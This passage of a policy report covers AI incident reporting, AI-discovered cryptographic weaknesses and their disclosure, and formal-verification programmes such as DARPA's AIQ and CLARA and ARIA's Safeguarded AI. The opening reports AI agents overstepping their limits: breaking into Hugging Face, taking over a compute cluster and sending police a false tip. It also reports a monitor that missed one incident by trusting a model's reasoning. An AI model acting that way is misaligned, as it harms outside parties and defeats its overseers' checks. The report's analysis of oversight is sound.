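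A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would also not have helped with the longest delays.

| Incident | Began | Developer or tester noticed | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 10 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | 9 September |
| AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
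| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

The Philadelphia police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a duty to monitor agents while they work would have shortened it more than a duty to report quickly.

On the day of Anthropic's October report, US officials said AI companies must now notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. UA.News notes that the announcement named no means of enforcement or penalties.

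International arrangements are even looser. Axios reported that the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit with China in September 2026. The channel would mainly help prevent misunderstandings. For at least five days, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. If runaway American agents had entered a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken them for a state attack. For a similar reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of accidental or unexplained nuclear incidents. But a government can warn its rival only about what it knows, and during those five days even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible.

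Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web. The call sets no deadlines, so for OpenAI and Anthropic it adds little to the European code.

### The example of air accidents

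Aviation has a stricter system. After a crash in the United States, the airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. The NTSB is independent of the aviation regulator and decides what to investigate. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts but do not write the conclusions. The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents. Courts may not use its report as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be frank.

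The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent root-cause investigations of misbehaving agents. An AI-incident investigator with the NTSB's powers could have examined the ignored warnings in May and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster after 13 July, which METR and Redwood's agreement did not cover. It could also have ordered OpenAI to keep the research model available for experiments. OpenAI deactivated the model and barred its researchers from using it, which was a sensible way to contain it but made its behaviour harder to study.

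The first problem with the comparison to airliner crashes is that an AI break-in can go unnoticed. Two of Anthropic's victims did not know that anything had happened. An investigator that waited for a call would miss many cases, so it would need the power to search companies' records. The volume of records would also be a problem. Anthropic's first-stage scan left 9.2 million transcripts to read, and the company used Claude to read them.

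The most informative record of an AI agent is the reasoning it wrote, which can be wrong or misleading, whereas a flight recorder measures speed and altitude regardless of what the pilots believe. One of Anthropic's newer monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. However, investigators can replay an agent's run hundreds of times with small changes, which they cannot do with a plane crash.

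AI models are also replaced faster than aircraft. Under international rules, air-accident investigators should produce a final report within a year if possible, and airliners of the same type will usually still be flying then. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 within about three months. An AI investigator would therefore have to publish its first findings within weeks and concentrate on training methods and test procedures, which usually outlast any one model.

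## Weaknesses in cryptography found by AI in November and December 2026

In late 2026 AI models found two sets of weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and proving who sent it. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about methods intended to withstand quantum computers. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced weaknesses in other methods, which the internet relies on today, but did not name them. AISI could stop its runaway agents within about an hour because they ran on its own machines, but nobody can switch off a mathematical discovery. If a discovery weakens a method that millions of computers use, the only lasting remedy is to replace the method on all of them.

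### What public-key cryptography protects

A browser and a bank can encrypt a payment quickly once they share a secret key, but they first have to agree on that key over a network where others may be listening. Public-key cryptography solves this by giving the bank two related keys, one public and one private. In the simplest version, the browser creates a new secret key and encrypts it with the bank's public key, so that only the private key can decrypt it. Both sides then use the secret key to encrypt the payment.

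Such keys also make digital signatures possible. A software company signs an update with its private key, and each laptop checks the signature with the public key before installing it. A thief who worked out the private key could send malicious software to those laptops in the company's name. Government networks use encryption to protect messages and signatures to check that a login or an order is genuine.

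Anyone with unlimited time could calculate the private key from the public one. RSA, one of the most common methods, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a certain product. Multiplying 53 by 61 takes seconds, but finding the two factors of 3,233 by hand takes much longer, and a common size of RSA key uses a product with 617 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative, relies on a different problem that involves repeatedly adding points on a curve. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts have produced no solution fast enough to be dangerous. Since banks, cloud providers and armed forces all use these few methods, a fast solution could lead to a common-cause failure far larger than Amazon's outage.

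### Post-quantum cryptography and lattices

A large enough quantum computer would solve both problems quickly, because it uses quantum effects to do certain calculations much faster than an ordinary computer. Existing quantum computers are far too small. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number one had factored without cheating by October 2025 was 15. But attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are already storing such data.

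Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy on graph paper, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds of dimensions.

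The same difficulty appears in equations that contain small errors. Suppose 3*x* + 5*y* = 47 and 2*x* + 3*y* = 29. School algebra gives *x* = 4 and *y* = 7. If a small error changes 47 to 48, the same algebra gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 9. Lattice schemes hide the private key in hundreds of equations like these, with an error in almost every one. The key's owner knows the right values, and so can recognise the errors and remove them.

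Hundreds of equations take up a lot of space, so ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, in which a short pattern generates the rest. Even so, two computers must exchange 2,272 bytes to agree on a key with a typical version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 bytes for a modern elliptic-curve method (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*). Unstructured lattices have no such pattern for an attacker to exploit, but they are slower.

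### Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November

Unreleased Claude models found the results in all four papers. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems, including variants related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time if the problems grow in a certain way, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Anthropic also published computer-checked proofs of the main claims.

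The number of steps in a quasi-polynomial algorithm can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, but it grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. One example is an algorithm that takes *n* to the power log₂*n* steps. If *n* is 1,024, or 2¹⁰, then log₂*n* is 10 and the algorithm takes (2¹⁰)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

| Type of growth | Steps | *n* = 1,024 | *n* = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | *n*³ | 2³⁰ | 2³³ |
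| Quasi-polynomial | *n* to the power log₂*n* | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹²¹ |
| Exponential | 2ⁿ | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2²⁰⁴⁸ |

A quasi-polynomial attack can still be impractical. At a billion steps a second, 2³⁰ steps take about a second, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps take 40 trillion years. Cryptographers care about such attacks because they normally respond to a better attack by making keys longer, which slows a quasi-polynomial attack much less than an exponential one. Doubling *n* squares the work of the exponential attack in the table, but multiplies the work of the quasi-polynomial one by only about two million.

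The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers, reached a similar conclusion about the new algorithm. The standards' security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed if designers scaled them up in a certain way, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

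The attack is useless against ML-KEM and ML-DSA at the sizes people use. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest versions. NIST intended the smallest version of ML-KEM to be at least as hard to break as a cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so the best attacks already known need far less work than the new one, though they are also impractical.

An attack can be faster in theory and slower in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2 to the power *n*/4 steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power 10(log₂*n*)². At *n* = 1,024, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰. At *n* = 8,192, the new attack is faster, with 2¹⁶⁹⁰ steps against 2²⁰⁴⁸, but neither could ever finish.

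The other three papers support the security of lattice methods, and Anthropic said they raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. It was less confident about the long-term security of structured ones, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether improvements could ever threaten the real standards. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the group, thought the gap was still very large, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

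### The unnamed weaknesses announced on 5 December

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the other weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard about them from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), published by the news site The Record. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, also received a briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the matter "a big deal" but could not give details, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

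The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The announcement did not identify the algorithms. Because Anthropic had published its papers on 30 November, Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* and other reports linked the warning to those papers. On 3 December the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's papers. The companies came forward on 5 December.

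They said the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not say whether both companies had found the same weakness, so the two discoveries may not confirm each other.

The advice that everyone adopt post-quantum standards suggests a problem with RSA, elliptic curves or something similar, because those standards replace public-key methods. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, said one possible explanation was a faster way for ordinary computers to solve one of the mathematical problems these methods rely on, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Whitehouse would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

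A weakness can also be serious even if it doesn't let anyone read a bank's traffic. NIST estimates that breaking an RSA key of the common size takes about 2¹¹² steps. A hypothetical machine that does a billion billion steps a second would need about 160 million years. A method a million times faster would cut that to 160 years, which is still too slow for a thief but leaves a much smaller safety margin against further discoveries.

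### How officials and cryptographers responded

The NSA's advice of 2 December covers national security systems, which include classified networks, military command and weapons. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the main steps. Owners should find out where they use vulnerable cryptography, require approved post-quantum algorithms in new equipment and plan to replace hardware that cannot change. They should isolate and monitor systems that they cannot fix immediately. The NSA called the AI discoveries and progress in quantum computing a "significant threat", but in a joint statement with the other two agencies it found no "immediate and widespread threat". Both descriptions can be true if an attack is still expensive or very few people know how to carry it out.

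NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. It gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

British officials were calmer. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, advised organisations to keep to the agency's existing deadlines and most users to take a "measured approach". Whitehouse considered the timetable sufficient and said people need not worry about their bank accounts, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition, thought 2031 was too long to wait. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing how bad the weaknesses are.

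CIRG's advice concerned only the lattice papers. It opposed any delay in adopting the new standards, because the new attack would need a far larger quantum computer than breaking the older methods would. It recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. For example, a browser could derive its key from both an elliptic-curve secret and an ML-KEM secret, so an attacker would have to break both. Hybrids look especially sensible after the December announcement, since the two sets of findings concern different mathematics. CIRG also asked NIST to standardise more varied methods, even less efficient ones. Otherwise much of the internet would go from depending on RSA and elliptic curves to depending on structured lattices.

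### Why replacement takes years

U.S. government deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography run from 2027 to 2035. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gives the deadlines for national security systems, and MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives those for other federal agencies.

| Who | What must happen | Deadline |
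|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New commercial systems support post-quantum methods | From 1 January 2027 |
| US national security systems | Old systems that cannot do so go out of use | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | The most important systems switch their key agreement | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies | The most important systems switch their signatures | End of 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Remaining systems switch | 2035 |
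| Large British organisations | Have a migration plan | 2028 |
| British organisations | Finish the highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 |
| British organisations | Finish the whole migration | 2035 |

OpenAI and Anthropic intend to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

Web encryption has moved quickly to post-quantum methods, partly because a few companies control most browsers and many of the large servers. By December 2026, 73% of human traffic reaching Cloudflare's network had post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. That figure is a poor guide to progress on post-quantum signatures, since Cloudflare began its major push on them only in 2025.

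An organisation may not know which cryptographic methods it uses. Many applications and devices come with their own cryptographic software, so a hospital might have to update its scanners, door locks and payroll program through three different suppliers. Some older devices also lack the memory or processing power for larger keys.

The hardest cases are devices with a permanent key in the chip that they use to check the first software they run at startup. If the signature method that key relies on is broken, an ordinary update may not help, because an attacker could forge the signature on the update. The owner then has to replace the hardware. A controller that a power company buys in 2026 could easily still be running in 2045.

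Data encrypted with an old method also has to stay secret after the switch to a new one, because switching cannot protect copies that a spy has already stored. If a hospital sends its last medical record with the old method in 2035, and the record must stay private for 20 years, the old method has to remain secure until 2055.

### Withholding the methods or letting outsiders check them

In July 2026 Anthropic had disclosed a weakness much more openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, and they withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*. Outsiders could check the result by running the code, which recovered keys from a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours.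 Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a modest speed-up is harder to check. Even when a computer has verified the proof, experts must judge whether the theorem means what its authors think it means.

Publishing the HAWK attack endangered nobody, because no production system depended on HAWK. A practical attack on a method in daily use would help criminals as soon as it was published, while the method's owners might need years to replace it. This is a strong argument for withholding the December methods. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend, since an organisation with limited money would like to know which of its systems to fix first. But naming them would also show rival researchers where to look, and a flaw is easier to find once people know it exists.

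The weaknesses may not stay secret for long. AISI had found that open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed ones after four to seven months. If mathematical ability spreads at a similar rate, others could rediscover the weaknesses well before 2031. The findings are also worth stealing, and a thief would have much less to copy than with a set of model weights.

Partial secrecy causes its own problems, as the lattice papers showed. Anthropic gave them to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that rumours grew for the next two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. Elon Musk repeated one of them. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen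 a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, puts more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the papers.

The public evidence for the December findings consists of the companies' statements and the NCSC's confirmation that one discovery is valid. A small group of outside cryptographers could examine the methods under strict secrecy and publish only a judgement of how urgent the danger is. The companies could also prove that an attack works without explaining it, by accepting a new public key from an outsider and returning the private key. That test would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would work only if the attack could be completed in a practical amount of time, at least on a shortened key. Neither company has given a date for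 publishing its methods. A date would be hard to set because some of the devices at risk will need new chips, whereas software makers can often fix a bug within weeks.

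## Mathematical guarantees for software and AI: DARPA's AIQ and CLARA programmes

Anthropic published computer-checked proofs with its lattice papers, and engineers use the same technique on software. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Testing covers only the cases tried, which is why the 3/*n* rule requires so many trials, but one proof can cover every case the specification describes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds two programmes that try to bring such guarantees to AI. In Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), researchers look for mathematics that can predict what a model will be able to do. Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) combines learned models with logical rules.

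### Specification, model and proof

Suppose a bank wants to verify a program that moves money between two accounts. The work has three steps:

1. Write a specification. Here, a transfer must never change the total amount in the two accounts.
2. Model the program in mathematics. If the balances are *a* and *b* and the transfer is *t*, the program replaces *a* with *a* − *t* and *b* with *b* + *t*.
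3. Have a computer check a proof that the model meets the specification. Here, (*a* − *t*) + (*b* + *t*) = *a* + *b*, whatever the three numbers are.

The proof is correct, but the program could still fail badly. The specification allows negative transfers, so a customer who "sends" −£100 takes £100 from somebody else. The model is also too simple. A program that stores pence in a common 32-bit format cannot record a balance above about £21.5 million, and one more deposit could turn a balance near that limit negative. Engineers can fix both mistakes, but the proof checker will not detect them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) therefore describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee only "given specified assumptions".

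### What seL4 and Amazon proved, and what it cost

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory and devices every other program can use. In 2009 its developers in Australia completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. Testing and ordinary use had exposed 16 bugs, and the verification found another 144. The kernel took about two person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20, nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

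The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a few hundred lines of low-level code worked correctly. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors. They still do not cover attacks such as Spectre, revealed in 2018, which uses tiny differences in a processor's timing to extract secrets.

DARPA tested verified software against attacks in its HACMS programme. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by friendly hackers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

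Amazon often uses a method that takes less work. Since 2011 its engineers have written precise models of how the machines in a cloud service exchange messages, then used a program called a model checker to explore the possible sequences of events. In the DynamoDB database, the checker found a flaw that could lose data after a particular sequence of 35 steps. Ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed it. Amazon's engineers reported in 2015 that colleagues needed only two or three weeks to learn the method and get useful results. The guarantee is weaker than seL4's because the checker examines a simplified design, usually with only a few machines, rather than the code that runs. The DynamoDB model also did not cover the address-updating software that failed in October 2025.

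Amazon has also verified the engine that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud, which it does a billion times a second. The company rebuilt the engine over four years, proved that the new code met a specification, and compared its decisions with the old engine's on a huge number of real requests. When Amazon switched over in 2024, the new engine was three times as fast. Verification probably helped, because engineers can try bold optimisations if they can prove that the results stay the same.

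Some officials think these methods are ready for general use. *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) quotes DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, as telling more than 300 people in June 2025 that it was "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era". The events of 2026 did not support this claim. DARPA's announcement at the same meeting was more modest. It offered defence companies seed money to try existing tools and measure how much work they required.

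### Why neural networks are harder

Nobody can explain the purpose of each weight in a neural network the way a kernel's developer can explain each function. It is still possible to prove some properties of the network as a whole.

A network consists of many simple units. One of them might take two inputs and output max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂), meaning it calculates 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose the inputs are sensor readings, with *x*₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The result is smallest when *x*₁ is lowest and *x*₂ is highest, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both are positive, so the unit never replaces the result with zero, and its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8.

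This calculation is a complete certificate. If a vehicle brakes whenever the output is above 1, it will brake for every pair of readings in those ranges.

The example can be extended with a second unit, max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂), whose output lies between 1.3 and 1.7. The network's final output, the first unit minus the second, equals *x*₁ − 2*x*₂, which lies between −0.3 and 0.3. A computer that tracks only the two units' ranges will calculate looser bounds, from 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5 to 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5. An output of −0.5 would require *x*₁ to be 0.9 in one unit and 1.1 in the other at the same time.

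The calculated range is two-thirds wider than the true one after one extra layer. If the overestimate grew by the same factor at every layer, the calculated range would be about 165 times as wide as the true one after ten layers, and the certificate would be useless.

Better methods keep track of how the units depend on one another, but they can have too many cases to check. A unit behaves differently depending on whether its sum is positive or negative, and if either is possible, an exact proof may have to consider both. With 30 such units there can be 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and with 300 there can be more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Practical tools consider both cases only for the units that matter most and accept looser bounds on the rest.

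These tools have improved greatly. In 2017 researchers proved properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks that had 300 units each. By 2022 an annual competition for verification tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Entrants could prove that certain small changes to an image would not alter its classification. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, almost 3,000 times as many as VGG-16.

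Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of size by ignoring what is inside the network. It runs the network on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins in at least a share *p* of noisy copies, then no change to the input smaller than

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, *R* is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Researchers had used this on an image system with more than 800 million weights by 2022. The disadvantages are that each answer can take thousands of runs, and that *p* comes from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence.

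Neither approach solves the problem of measuring how much a change to a text alters its meaning. The size of a change to an image can be expressed as a number, but two sentences can share no words and mean the same thing, or differ only by the word "not" and mean the opposite. *The Singapore Consensus* concluded in 2025 that existing techniques could not provide strong assurance about how frontier models behave.

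### AIQ: predicting what nobody has tested

AIQ investigates whether mathematics can predict a model's performance on problems outside the tests it has taken, a more modest aim than proving the model safe. DARPA's *AIQ* explains the motivation, which is that developers give models quizzes like those they would give a person, but have no reason to expect the same answers if someone rewords the questions.

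DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the work into three levels. At the first, researchers use results on some problems to predict results on similar ones. One suggested tool is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function's output can change. In the unit above, if neither input changes by more than 0.1, the output can't change by more than 0.3. A single test at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.5 gives 1.5, so the output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8 whenever each input is within 0.1 of its tested value. This is the same certificate as before.

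The second level covers whole classes of problems and how skills combine. At the third, researchers try to determine which model design will do best on a given class of problems, ideally before training the model.

Predicting when an ability will appear may be easier than it once seemed. DARPA's call cites research that attributes the apparently sudden arrival of some abilities in larger models to the way they were scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as a success only if all ten are right. As accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, success on the whole task goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Someone who measured accuracy on each step could have predicted this rise, which looks sudden if only completed tasks are counted.

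DARPA has theory teams develop the mathematics and a separate evaluation team test its predictions on real models such as Llama. No organisation may do both, and government staff help to design the tests. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the software company's $3.7 million contract to build MAGNET, the test system. Kitware also plans "evaluation cards" that record a system's claims and limits as a kind of contract between developers and evaluators. If the teams complete the cards before testing, it will be harder to adjust a theory to fit the results.

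The theory teams' predictions at the first level should be within 5% of the measured value. That accuracy would be impressive for a new theory, but it is too low for dangerous work. For example, a theory that predicted a model would get 99.9% of answers right would pass if the model got 96% right. The model would then make 40 errors per 1,000 answers instead of the predicted one.

AIQ has two 18-month phases. DARPA told bidders to budget for a start on 15 January 2025, so the first phase would end in July 2026 and the second in January 2028. DARPA does not seem to have published results for the programme as a whole, though individual researchers with AIQ funding have. One of them contributed to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026).

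Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested AIQ's premise about rewording. They had a model paraphrase questions from four factual and mathematical benchmarks, and discarded any paraphrase that was too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks on meaning. They put the questions to 13 models, using settings that removed randomness from the answers.

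Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points. But for some models, the original wording and the majority of the rewordings gave different results on more than a fifth of the questions, up to 23%. Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting answers. An average can hide these changes. If rewording 100 questions turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the model's score stays the same although a fifth of its results have changed.

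Human checkers agreed that 92% to 98% of the sampled pairs had the same meaning, so a few of the changes may come from faulty paraphrases. The newest models in the study were from the GPT-4.1 generation, and current ones may well be more consistent. The study is good evidence that ordinary scores overstate reliability. However, it measures the problem after the models have answered, and AIQ needs a theory that predicts which questions a model will get wrong.

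Soheil Feizi, one of that study's researchers, also works on a project funded by a $1.8 million DARPA award to the University of Maryland and New York University. The award is probably part of AIQ. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, the team will use smoothing and other tools to make models' answers more consistent. It will also study adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep working correctly while someone tries to make it fail.

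### CLARA: learning with rules inside

CLARA responds to a trade-off between two kinds of AI. Machine learning handles images, speech and other messy data well, but its answers are hard to verify or explain. Automated reasoning, in which a program applies explicit logical rules, can supply a proof of each answer, but it is limited to what its rules contain, and its calculations can become too long to be practical. According to DARPA's *CLARA*, companies usually attach a few reasoning tools to a language model, which gives weak assurance. DARPA wants researchers to build the reasoning into the system instead.

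In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026) gives DeepProbLog as an existing example. It trains a neural network and a set of rules together. In a typical task, the network reads two handwritten digits and a rule adds them. Suppose the network gives the first digit a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, and the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 6. The rule then gives a 72% chance that the total is 8, 18% that it is 9, 8% that it is 13 and 2% that it is 14. The system can learn to read digits from pairs of images labelled only with their totals, because the rule shows which pairs of digits could have produced each total.

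A user can trace any answer back through the addition to the two digits, but the proof covers only the addition. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the rule will still add correctly, but it will use 8 instead of 3.

The same limit applies to Grosof's military examples, one of which is a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. Engineers might prove that a system obeys the rule for every bus it detects. If it fails to detect one bus in 100, the proof does not protect the people on that bus. CLARA's approach would still be an improvement, since investigators could tell whether the detector or the rule had failed.

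Long calculations are the other obstacle. A system that reasons about 600 uncertain yes-or-no statements might need a probability for every combination, or 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440. Real problems seldom divide so neatly, and a system that assumes independence where there is none will give wrong probabilities even if its proof is valid.

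DARPA requires each team developing a new approach to combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning in the first phase, and to add another kind of machine learning in the second. The system's answers must be fully verifiable, and it must make no more errors than the best existing system. Other teams will build a software library that connects the approaches, and joint hackathons will test whether they work together.

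Each winning team can receive up to $2 million, which DARPA (2026) clarified is not the budget for the whole programme. At an illustrative $200,000 a year per researcher, $2 million would pay for five people for two years. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. A DARPA (2026) amendment moved the proposal deadline to 17 April and the expected start to 22 June 2026, so the work should end in June 2028 if both phases go ahead.

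By early December DARPA did not seem to have named the winning teams or published any results, which is not surprising less than six months after the planned start. The Defense Department is funding similar work elsewhere. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million university project, led from Rutgers, to combine machine learning with rules.

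### Britain's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, has put £59 million into a related programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's original aim, in 2024, was to build "gatekeepers". Before an AI system could adjust a power grid, for example, it would have to prove that its plan stayed within agreed safety limits in a mathematical model of the grid. ARIA also hoped to encourage agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

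In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that would have developed specialised AI for the programme, because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA redirected the money to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. Nora Ammann, the current director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

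The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Small teams will build critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a central team of hackers will attack each result. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these systems have moved from dedicated wires to the internet.

Ammann still sees promise in systems that contain neural networks. One approach is to have AI search for a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller has to keep a grid's frequency steady, and *x* is the deviation from the target. If each step provably shrinks *x* by at least 20%, then *x*² falls to at most 64% of its previous value each time, so the deviation can never grow. Engineers call a quantity like *x*² a Lyapunov function. For a complicated system, people may be unable to guess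 such a function, but a neural network can learn a candidate, which a small trusted program can then check.

| Programme | What it would guarantee | Known funding | Planned dates | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIQ | Performance on untested problems | $3.7m for evaluation, plus theory awards | January 2025 to January 2028 | Individual papers |
| CLARA | Answers from systems that combine learning and rules | Up to $2m per team | June 2026 to June 2028 | No results announced |
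| Safeguarded AI | Properties of critical software and control systems | £59m | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Tools funded, cybersecurity teams not yet announced |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is still inviting cybersecurity proposals about a year before it ends. That leaves enough time to build a convincing firewall, but probably not the power-grid controllers in the original plan.

### Can anyone specify safe behaviour?

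All three programmes face the objection that nobody can write a full specification of safe behaviour. A hospital can specify that a pump must never exceed the maximum dose for a patient's weight, but it can't write a formula for good advice to a frightened patient. The difficulty is partly political, because writing a specification also means deciding how much risk is acceptable and whose preferences count. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, and accepts that as proofs become automatic, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them.

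The objection seems decisive against any claim to have proved a general-purpose model safe, but it is much weaker against narrow guarantees. Google found in 2020 that about 70% of the serious security bugs in its Chrome browser were memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list. A proof that a program never makes such errors would remove that whole category without anyone having to define safety first.

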